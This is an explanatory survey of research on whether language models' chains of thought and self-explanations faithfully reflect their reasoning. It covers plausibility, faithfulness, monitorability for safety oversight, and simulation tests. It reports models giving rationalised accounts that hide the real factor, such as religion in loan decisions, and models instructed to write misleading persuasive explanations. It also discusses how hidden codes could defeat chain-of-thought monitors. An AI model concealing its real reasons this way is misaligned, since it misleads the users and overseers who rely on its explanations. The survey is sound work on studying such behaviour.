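# Evaluating whether language models' chains of thought and self-explanations are faithful

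## What a model's explanation can be judged for

Large language models, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give reasons for their answers. A doctor may read those reasons before accepting a suggested diagnosis, or an auditor may search them for signs of discrimination. These uses make sense only if the reasons bear some relation to how the model reached its answer. Researchers have devised many tests of that relation, but the tests often measure different things under the same name, so the terms need to be defined first.

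A self-explanation is any account that a model gives of its own answer. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, and developers train reasoning models to write a long one. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, expresses the difference in conditional probabilities, where x is the input, y is the answer and z is the explanation. In the post-hoc order, the model draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y). With a chain of thought, it draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z). Only the chain of thought can therefore influence the answer, and the formula does not guarantee that it does.

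Suppose a lender uses a model to decide loan applications. The model rejects one and writes, "The applicant's income is too low for the sum requested." In fact, the model rejected the application because of the postcode. It would have approved the loan if the applicant had the same income but a different postcode.

Real models do something similar. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one version and approved the other. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, calling it an insurmountable concern in the rejection and saying creditworthiness outweighed it in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, and where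 the decision flipped, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion as a reason. The effect is small and a single flipped pair could be chance, so the evidence is the imbalance across all the applications.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and correctness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Most later work relies on this distinction. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply it to language models that explain themselves, and count an explanation as plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning.

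Plausibility relates a text to a reader, so it varies with what the reader knows. A loan officer who remembers approving smaller incomes last week will find the income sentence less convincing than the applicant does. Faithfulness relates the text to a computation, so one and the same sentence can be faithful in one case and unfaithful in another:

| What the model writes | What decided the matter | Plausible | Faithful |
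|---|---|---|---|
| "Income is too low" | The postcode | Yes | No |
| "Income is too low" | The income | Yes | Yes |
| "The postcode ends in a 7" | The last digit of the postcode | No | Yes |
| "The applicant's first name is too short" | The postcode | No | No |

A lender should most want to see the faithful but absurd explanation, because it exposes a broken model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that measures of plausibility still give it a low score, since an accurate account of an implausible process will be implausible too. The convincing but unfaithful explanation does the most harm. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. There is reason to expect such explanations from language models in particular.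 Agarwal and colleagues argue that current training favours plausibility, since models learn from large amounts of human writing and then from human feedback on their responses.

Neither property shows whether the model's answer was right. If the rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, the rejection was a mistake, and a faithful explanation would describe the reasoning that led to it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise defines plausibility without regard to whether the model was correct. A stated reason can also be true without being the model's reason. The applicant's income may fall below the lender's usual minimum, which would make "income is too low" a true statement and a respectable ground for refusal, even though this model refused for a different reason.

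### Dependence on the text and use by a reader

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness requires the text to reflect the factors that decided the answer. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the text. Only a chain of thought can meet this second requirement, because the text has to come before the answer. Researchers usually test for causal faithfulness by cutting or altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

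An explanation can do well on dependence and badly on reporting. Suppose the applicant's postcode makes the model more likely to write "income is too low", and that sentence then leads the model to reject the application. Deleting the sentence would change the rejection to an approval, so the answer depends on the text, but the text doesn't mention the postcode. The reverse can also happen, when the model accurately writes that the postcode counts against the applicant but would have rejected the application without writing anything.

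Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring dependence and reporting separately. First, a model may not need its chain of thought, since chains of thought often improve accuracy only slightly outside mathematics, and more capable models may manage more tasks without them. Second, a model could rely on its own text but use words in a sense that no reader would guess, either because their meanings gradually drifted or because the model uses a hidden code.

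An auditor at the lender may want something narrower than either kind of faithfulness. If she only wants to catch the use of postcodes, a chain of thought that reveals this is enough, even if it omits half of the computation. She needs monitorability, which is whether a reader, human or machine, can detect a given behaviour from the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) define this as a monitor detecting the behaviour from the reasoning or the response more accurately than a baseline does on held-out cases. Calling a text monitorable therefore requires naming the behaviour and the monitor.

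Monitorability matters most to researchers who hope to catch AI systems misbehaving. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a chain of thought can be a valuable safety check without representing the whole reasoning process. They distinguish tasks where a model needs to think out loud from tasks where it merely tends to. A model can't solve a hard enough problem without writing down intermediate steps. Rejecting a loan is probably not that hard, so the model can weigh the postcode without mentioning it, and the auditor is relying on the model's tendency to think out loud.

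Two studies by Li and colleagues suggest caution about treating evidence of faithfulness as evidence of monitorability, or the reverse. In one, the reasoning model DeepSeek-14B looked for security holes in code. The researchers found a direction in its internal activations that was associated with naming a vulnerability. Suppressing it changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is weak evidence (p = 0.051) that the stated step is linked to the model's computation. A jury of three language models then graded the analyses, given the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. It gave the right grade 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time.

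In the other study, a false claim of expert endorsement swayed the model's answers to exam questions. A monitor distinguished the swayed answers from the unswayed ones in all 22 test cases, but a rule that looked only at the final answer would have done as well. Seven attempts to locate the influence inside the model failed. We can't tell from the monitor's perfect score whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

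In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure monitorability because they see no way to measure faithfulness directly. They have a language model score two components from 0 to 4: legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). Five reasoning models averaged above 95% of the maximum on both. The lender's model would probably score well too, because "Income is too low, so reject" is easy to follow and complete as an argument, even though it doesn't mention the postcode. Partly for this reason, Emmons and colleagues restrict their scores to difficult tasks, since on easy ones the text may be a rationalisation unrelated to the computation.

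### Three assumptions beneath the tests

When Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the field in 2020, many researchers explained models with heat maps, which score how much each input word affected the decision. Researchers had not agreed on what makes an explanation match a model's reasoning process, and each group proposed its own test. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests, which they state without claiming they are true.

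The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It follows that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Researchers have applied this by training a second model to mimic the first one's decisions while producing different explanations. It also follows that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own. Prediction tests apply this by asking a person who sees only the input and the explanation to predict the model's decision. The assumption is shaky because, in a town where low incomes cluster in certain postcodes, a model that uses only incomes and a model that uses only postcodes could make the same decision on every application.

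Consistency tests rest on the prediction assumption, which holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It follows that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outcomes. For example, if a model rejects two nearly identical applicants, citing income for one and length of employment for the other, at least one explanation looks suspect. Researchers test for this by changing the input slightly and checking whether the explanation stays the same. With images, they can change every pixel value by a tiny amount. Text has no equivalent, because replacing a word may change the meaning slightly or completely.

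According to the linearity assumption, some parts of the input matter more to the model than others, and the parts contribute independently. This implies that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. Erasure tests also depend on the assumption. They check whether the decision changes when the words an explanation ranks highest are deleted, or stays the same when the lowest-ranked words are deleted. This assumption could also fail. The lender's model might use income only for applicants from certain postcodes, in which case income and postcode would not contribute independently to the decision.

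### Why a test can refute but not certify

In the loan example, the reader knows from the start that the postcode decided the outcome, but nobody evaluating a real language model has that kind of knowledge. The model's strategies form during training, spread over billions of computations for every word, and according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) they "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Human judges can't supply the missing knowledge either, since anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need an explanation. The exception is a model simple enough to read. If the lender used a published points table, evaluators could check an explanation against its rules, an approach that *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes for transparent models.

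For everything else, evaluators intervene by changing the postcode, running the model again, and seeing whether the rejection becomes an approval. Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank have objected that such tests don't examine the model's inner workings and so measure only self-consistency, a weaker property. Siegel and colleagues reply that a change in output does show that the true process depends on the postcode in this context, and that one can then check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. The reply seems right, but each intervention reveals only one dependence and leaves the rest of the process unknown.

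Tests can therefore show that an explanation is unfaithful more easily than they can show that it is faithful. If a new postcode reverses the decision and the explanation mentioned only income, that one case shows that the explanation left out something that mattered. An explanation that passes the test may still omit a factor that mattered, such as the applicant's first name, because nobody thought to vary it. Proof would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe of the prediction assumption. Evidence of unfaithfulness is also open to doubt when it relies on one of the three assumptions. Two models that make the same decisions but receive different explanations may reason differently, in which case both explanations could be faithful.

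Jacovi and Goldberg thought the search for counterexamples had become unproductive because it would always find one. An explanation approximates a computation and so loses information. "Income is too low" summarizes many different computations, and on some inputs it won't match what the model computed. Every method therefore fails a strict yes-or-no test, which makes the test useless for choosing between methods. They called instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness, and for a way to say when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. The degree might vary across models and tasks, so that a method is adequate for film reviews but not for question answering. It might also vary across inputs. The lender's model could explain itself reliably for applicants with very low incomes but unreliably for those near the threshold, where the postcode decides the outcome.

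They left the formal definition to others, and later papers have proposed some. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, so an explanation is more faithful the more it helps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, both of which must be chosen before anyone can judge an explanation. The importance scores that the explanation assigns must predict the effects of those interventions to within ξ, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs or internal states that the interventions produce. The same paper claims that chains of thought fail the first condition because nothing couples the text to the computation. This claim is too sweeping, because how well a text predicts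 the effects of interventions has to be measured for each model, and on hard tasks, as Korbak and colleagues argue, long computations have to pass through the text.

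## What human ratings of explanations measure

Most studies of plausibility either ask people to rate a model's explanations or compare the explanations with people's own reasons, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026). Both methods need only the model's text, so they work on any model. Researchers have sometimes mistaken the resulting scores for evidence of faithfulness.

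### Rating scales and overlap scores

In a rating study, researchers show several people each explanation a model gives for its answers, ask for a rating on a fixed scale, and average the ratings. The meaning of the average depends on the question they ask. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024), three crowd workers judged each explanation of an answer to a commonsense question. They scored the answer on how convincing it seemed before and after they read the explanation, and scored the explanation on its fluency and factual correctness, choosing 1, 3 or 5 each time.

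Other studies ask about trust or understanding. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had people rate their trust in an answer from 1 to 7, given its explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked readers whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Readers have only the text to go on when they answer this last question, even though it sounds like one about faithfulness.

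In an overlap study, people mark the input words that justify a decision, or write a reason in their own words. A program then counts how many words the human's reason and the model's share. Suppose a loan application reads "She earns 900 monthly, changed jobs twice, lives in 4417", where 4417 is a postcode. A loan officer marks "earns 900 monthly" as the reason to reject it. When asked which words mattered, the model marks "earns 900 monthly, changed jobs twice".

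Three of the model's six words are also the officer's, so the precision P is 3/6. The model found all three of the officer's words, so the recall R is 3/3. The usual overlap score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

If the model had ignored her income and rejected her because of the postcode, it would still have scored a perfect 1 for marking only "earns 900 monthly" and 0 for marking "lives in 4417", the true reason.

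Counting shared words can also misjudge whether two free-text explanations mean the same thing. "Income is too low" and "She earns too little" share only the word "too", which gives an F1 of 0.25, while "Income is too low" and "Income is not too low" score 0.89. Researchers can avoid this by having a person or a language model compare the meanings. The problem with the postcode remains, because the explanation is still compared with what the loan officer would have said.

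### Why raters can't see the model's process

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. Spelled out, with one step that they leave implicit, their argument runs:

1. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, a person has to compare it with the process that produced the model's answer.
2. Raters don't know that process, or they wouldn't need the explanation.
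3. Raters therefore compare the explanation with something they do know, such as how they would have decided themselves.
4. A score that comes from this comparison measures plausibility.

Step 3 is implicit. The same argument rules out overlap scores, because people can neither recognise nor write down a model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to using correct answers as a standard. Evaluators need to assess explanations of a model's mistakes, and a standard built from correct answers favours explanations of what the model should have done.

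Palod and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer exam questions and a different model, DeepSeek-V3, write post-hoc explanations of R1's answers. In 83.0% of cases, readers said that V3's explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own chain of thought. R1's chain of thought may not have been faithful either, but V3's explanations can't have been a record of how R1 solved the problems, because V3 wrote them separately to justify answers that R1 had already given. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues, whose participants trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones when they saw the responses in isolation.

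Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing faithfulness by measuring how well people perform a task with the help of explanations, though this may seem more objective than asking for their opinions. They give a fictional case in which a system accompanies each answer with a heat map of the input. The heat map highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking heat maps and distrust the others.

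Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the system is right 70% of the time. A user who accepts every answer will be right equally often. A user who accepts answers whose heat maps highlight content words, and reverses those whose heat maps highlight punctuation marks, will be right every time. The heat maps are useful even though none of them describes anything the model did. No real system would separate right answers from wrong ones so neatly, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance.

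The argument's second step is weak because it treats knowledge of the model's process as all or nothing. An auditor who changes only the postcode on an application and sees a rejection become an approval learns one fact about how the model decided. She would still want explanations for the thousands of applications she hasn't tested.

A rater who sees the results of an intervention can therefore judge one aspect of faithfulness. But the evidence about the model comes from the intervention, and the rater only checks whether the explanation mentions the postcode, which a program could also do. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule concerns judgements of quality, so it arguably allows this kind of labelling. It would be a mistake to ask the auditor to rate the explanation's faithfulness from 1 to 5, because she still knows nothing about the rest of the process.

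### Whether people can tell which sentences mattered

The argument also assumes that people can't work out the model's process by reading carefully. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested part of this assumption in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They collected 30 chains of thought from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school arithmetic problems, and split each chain into sentences.

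Levy and colleagues tested whether one sentence influenced a later one by deleting the earlier sentence, keeping everything else up to the later one, and having the model write the later sentence again. They took the model's most probable word at each step, so that random sampling could not explain any difference. A language model then rated the similarity of the old and new versions out of 10. They counted a rating of 2 or less as influence and 8 or more as no influence, and left out the cases in between. They checked a sample of 200 by hand and found no errors.

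Each of the 50 test questions showed an arithmetic problem and the chain of thought up to a target sentence. Four earlier sentences were labeled, and the 80 participants had to pick the only one that had influenced the target. All participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. They earned a bonus for scoring well and spent a median of 44 seconds on each question.

Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. Neither a scientific background nor familiarity with reasoning texts made a detectable difference, and participants did no better on questions they spent longer on. Agreement among participants was not a good guide to the right answer either. On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was right 40% of the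 time. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 42%, but the results section gives 40%, and no whole number of questions out of 25 comes to 42%. Across all 50 questions, the most popular choice was also right 40% of the time.

Participants' scores differed greatly between the two models, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B's. The Qwen score is worse than guessing, which suggests that Qwen's text led participants towards the wrong sentences. But with so few questions per model, the low score might be due to chance in which questions were included.

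In one question, DeepSeek-R1 works out the price of 16 glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants who agreed on an answer thought this check depended on a sentence calculating the discount. It actually depended on the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model skipped the check and stated the total cost. It is hard to see how any reader could have guessed this.

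The example also shows that the test measures only whether deleting a sentence changes the wording of a later one, not whether the sentence contributed to the final answer. Deleting "Okay, let's see" changed what the model wrote next, but the phrase isn't a reason for anything, and the model may well have reached the same price without it. Because the model always wrote its most probable next word, even a slight change in the probabilities could produce a completely different sentence.

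Deleting one sentence at a time also misses information that appears twice. In another question, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the options contains this figure, but the problem also states it, so the model can still find it when that option is deleted. A participant who picked that option got no credit, even though it was a sensible guess about where the figure came from.

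The problems were also easy enough that the models solved all of them. On harder problems, where models need their written steps more, readers might find the important sentences easier to spot. Levy and colleagues expect their result to hold in other domains, but they tested only arithmetic. They found that people can't predict which deletion will change a model's next sentence. This doesn't show that people misunderstand why a model gave its final answer.

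The participants had more help than an ordinary rater, because each question showed them how the target sentence would have begun without the influential sentence. They saw the effect of the removal but still couldn't identify which sentence the researchers had removed. The auditor in the loan example, by contrast, can judge the explanation because she knows both that she altered the postcode and that the decision changed.

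### How explanations affect the people who rate them

Explanations may change what readers think of an answer even if they don't reveal the model's process. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured this using the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 commonsense questions. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People then rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer under each of these three conditions, giving 3,000 ratings. The researchers compared these with earlier ratings of the same answers without any argument.

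Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on questions about social situations and 0.45 points on general commonsense questions. They lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points, respectively. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect to hear arguments for the obvious. If someone argues that a dropped glass could plausibly break, a listener may wonder whether it will. Together, these changes shrank the average gap between right and wrong answers from 1.76 to 1.03 points on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the commonsense questions. Arguments against an answer had a larger effect, lowering the ratings of right answers by more than a point.

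Researchers often use language models as cheap substitutes for human raters. Palta and colleagues collected 13,600 ratings from 17 models and found that supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points, about twice as much as people's. The arguments also raised the models' ratings of right answers, while people's ratings of right answers fell. An explanation's effect on a model's ratings therefore isn't a reliable guide to its effect on a person's.

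These ratings were of answers, but they matter here because someone who rates an explanation usually sees the answer too, and will find it hard to judge the two separately. Palod and colleagues found that readers accepted an answer 86.7% of the time when they said the chain of thought had helped them understand how the AI reached it, and 35.6% of the time when they said it hadn't. Readers who found the chain of thought helpful were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with 55.8% of their judgements correct against 66.7%. The helpfulness ratings could be a result of readers' belief in the answer or a cause of it, and either would make them unreliable as a measure of the explanation alone.

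Ajwani and colleagues studied deliberately misleading explanations by telling models to convince an audience that a wrong answer was definitely correct. People rated how convincing the wrong answers were before and after reading the explanations. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. All three increases were statistically significant, but the last two were tiny. The study shows what these older models could do when told to persuade, not how often they misled people unprompted.

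The ratings that people gave before reading any explanation range from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three sets, even though all three concern the same kind of wrong answer to the same 500 questions. That difference is bigger than any the explanations made. Something about the raters or the occasion affected the ratings more than the text did, so these scores are a poor basis for comparing GPT-4's explanations with Claude's.

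People rated GPT-4's misleading explanations 4.68 out of 5 on average for factual correctness. Those ratings may have been accurate, because an explanation can argue for a wrong answer with true statements by leaving out facts that count against it. A rater who checks each statement will not notice the omission. When another version of GPT-4 examined the explanations for persuasive techniques, it found selective evidence in 79% of them and comparisons that made the chosen answer look better than the other options in 90%.

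### When people notice that an answer is wrong

Fan and colleagues showed 205 people 40 exam questions each, with a model's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The researchers had the model write its explanations in various styles and discarded those that scored lowest for trustworthiness, so that the remaining ones would be persuasive. Participants rated their trust in each answer and said what they based their rating on.

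Participants said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In these cases, average trust was nearly the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). When participants relied on their own knowledge instead, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that people trust misleading explanations almost as much as sound ones, but this holds only when people relied on the explanation. Across all cases, trust was about 0.37 points higher when the answer was right. Sorting cases by participants' stated reasons probably also makes people look more gullible than they were, because someone who spots a mistake is likely to credit their own knowledge, which leaves the unnoticed mistakes in the group who relied on the explanation.

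Participants noticed more mistakes when they could check the answer themselves. On easy questions, their trust ratings averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on difficult questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98). The most trusted explanations tended to have a neutral tone and to cite sources or statistics, while flattery and displays of empathy mostly lowered trust. A citation can therefore raise an explanation's rating whether or not the cited fact influenced the model.

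Palod and colleagues made checking difficult on purpose. They recruited people who had finished high school, and gave them questions from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of DeepSeek-R1's answers were right. Each of five groups of 25 people saw the answers with a different kind of explanation, or with none:

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
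|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Post-hoc argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Post-hoc arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column false trust. Their figures don't really support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Those who saw the chain of thought accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, as one would hope if the text were informative. Only people who saw the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers, by 3.8 percentage points. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

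People who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which is the most promising result. Palod and colleagues say that only these arguments improved people's judgement of both right and wrong answers, but in their table the summaries did too, by smaller margins.

A small study, *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer benefit. In it, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether one member of a network should trust another, given how other members had rated each other. Their accuracy was 28.97% higher and their confidence 24.73% higher with a language model's explanations than without them. The study did not measure whether the volunteers trusted the model.

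This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other results. Much depends on how often the model is right. Fan and colleagues showed people three wrong answers for every right one, so following the explanations was a bad strategy. On two of the networks that Wang and colleagues used, the model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.85 and 0.88 out of 1 at the same kind of task, so people who followed a model like this would do well. The small size of the puzzle may also have helped the volunteers. If an explanation traces a path from one member to another through a shared acquaintance, a reader can look for that path in the data. But as the heat-map case shows, better decisions are not evidence that the model reached its conclusions the way its explanations describe.

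### Experts, laypeople and disagreement

Even as measures of plausibility, ratings and overlap scores have problems. In an opinion paper without experiments, Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that studies ignore what the raters know. A layperson may be impressed by the medical terms in an explanation of a diagnosis, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed. They recommend taking raters' expertise into account when collecting and assessing ratings.

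The experiments above partly support this. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answer correctly judged whether it was right 80.0% of the time when they said they knew the solution, and 46.7% when they said they couldn't solve the problem. An average over both kinds of people depends on how many of each the researchers recruited. It also has no obvious meaning. For example, a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool would want to know separately what doctors think of its explanations and whether patients can follow them.

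Experts, however, are no better placed than laypeople to judge faithfulness. A loan officer knows a lot about lending but has no special knowledge of how a language model processes an application. Jacovi and Goldberg mention work by Kaur and colleagues (2019) in which even experts tended to trust explanations too much.

The other problem is that people can have different good reasons for the same decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where annotators with different backgrounds may disagree on whether a comment is hateful and why. Most overlap studies compare the model's explanation with a single human reason and treat any difference as a fault in the explanation.

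In the loan example, a second officer might also reject the application but mark "changed jobs twice". A model that marks "earns 900 monthly" then scores 1 against the first officer and 0 against the second. Researchers who take the higher score treat either reason as acceptable, while those who take the average, 0.5, penalise the model because the officers disagree. The higher score seems preferable when both reasons are legitimate, but someone who knows lending has to decide whether they are. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want researchers to accept several valid explanations and to check with domain experts that the metric suits the task.

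Average ratings can hide the same kind of disagreement. If half the raters give an explanation 1 and the other half give it 5, the average is 3, the same as if every rater had given it 3. The individual ratings are worth publishing so that readers can tell these cases apart.

### Where human ratings are the right tool

Human ratings are the right way to answer questions about people. A lender that wants to know whether rejected applicants can understand its letters should ask applicants. If it wants to know whether "income is too low" is an acceptable ground for refusing a particular loan, it should ask credit officers and lawyers. Neither question depends on how the model reached its decision, so the raters have all the information they need.

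Studies with people are also needed to find out whether explanations mislead them. Researchers need to know which answers are wrong, control how many there are, and include a group that sees answers without explanations, as Palod and colleagues did. They should separately report how often people accept right answers and wrong ones. In that study, chains of thought led people to accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, which a single trust score would have hidden.

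Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions. They suggest measuring people's accuracy, how long they take, and whether they overrule the model when they should. These are better measures than confidence, which can rise whether or not decisions improve. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so a lender that wants to use explanations to correct its model would also need evidence that they are faithful.

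Finally, human readers can provide labels for tests whose evidence about the model doesn't come from the readers' own judgments. They can note whether a chain of thought mentions a hint that the researchers planted, or supply a benchmark for an automatic metric. They can also read an explanation and predict the model's answer to a different input, which researchers then compare with its actual answer.

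## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

If the lender's model rejected an application because the income was too low, it should approve the same application with a high enough income, and a faithful explanation should help a reader predict this. In a simulation test, a person or another language model reads the explanation and makes such predictions. The explanation's simulatability is how much it helps that reader predict the model's behavior. A convincing explanation can still score badly if it leads the reader to wrong predictions.

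### How the test works

The test starts with an input x, the model's answer y and its explanation z. The researchers also need a counterfactual input x′, which is a version of x with something altered. They run the model on x′ and keep its new answer y′ hidden. A predictor P then guesses that answer twice:

Without the explanation: guess₁ = P(x, y, x′)

With the explanation: guess₂ = P(x, y, z, x′)

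Let A₁ and A₂ be the shares of correct guesses in the two phases. The simulatability gain is the difference:

Gain = A₂ − A₁

Suppose the lender's model decides by postcode alone. It rejects an applicant who earns 900 a month, lives in 4417 and has changed jobs twice. The predictor guesses what the model will do with four altered applications:

| What changes | Model's answer | Guess without explanation | Guess after "income is too low" | Guess after "the postcode is 4417" |
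|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to 3,000 | Reject | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Postcode | Approve | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| Income and postcode | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| One job change, not two | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Correct guesses | | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The true explanation has a gain of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the false one has a gain of 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. A gain of 0.25 sounds small, but no explanation could have done better, because the predictor already had three guesses right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the room for improvement:

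Normalised gain = (A₂ − A₁) / (1 − A₁)

This gives 1 for the true explanation and −1 for the false one.

### Precision and generality

Earlier researchers mostly asked people to predict the model's answer to the input being explained. The explanation can then give the answer away, for example by ending "so I reject the application". Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by asking about other inputs, and say they were the first to do so for free-text explanations.

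In one example, GPT-4 said that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

For each explanation, a language model wrote six or ten further questions that seemed relevant to it. Annotators then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers dropped the questions where it didn't. Precision is the share of remaining questions where the implied answer matched the actual answer of the model being tested.

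Generality measures how varied the remaining questions are. It is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. One of the similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words in the pair, ignoring words like "is" and "in". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six words, so their similarity is 0.5. If these were the only two questions, generality would also be 0.5.

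On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision ranged from 77% to 84% for explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chains of thought were no more precise than post-hoc explanations overall. As a check on the method, Chen and colleagues made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. People's ratings of the explanations' plausibility had a correlation of 0.01 with precision, although the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.39. This supports the earlier argument that ratings can't replace a test of the model's behaviour.

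Precision has two weaknesses. It has no baseline, so we can't tell how many answers people would have guessed correctly without reading the explanation. It also ignores the questions that annotators dropped, more than 40% of them on the yes-or-no dataset. A vague explanation can therefore imply few answers without lowering its score. Generality doesn't correct for this, because it measures the variety of the remaining questions, not their number. The two-phase test solves both problems by requiring a guess every time and comparing it with a guess made without the explanation.

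### How much explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of inputs. Most inputs described a real or realistic person, and the model had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign. The rest were dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Five language models acted as predictors, including four of the 18 tested.

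Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of about 35%. Across the models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. But on the driving dilemmas it averaged only 6%, and for Gemma 3 12B it was −30%, meaning that the model's explanations made the predictors less accurate.

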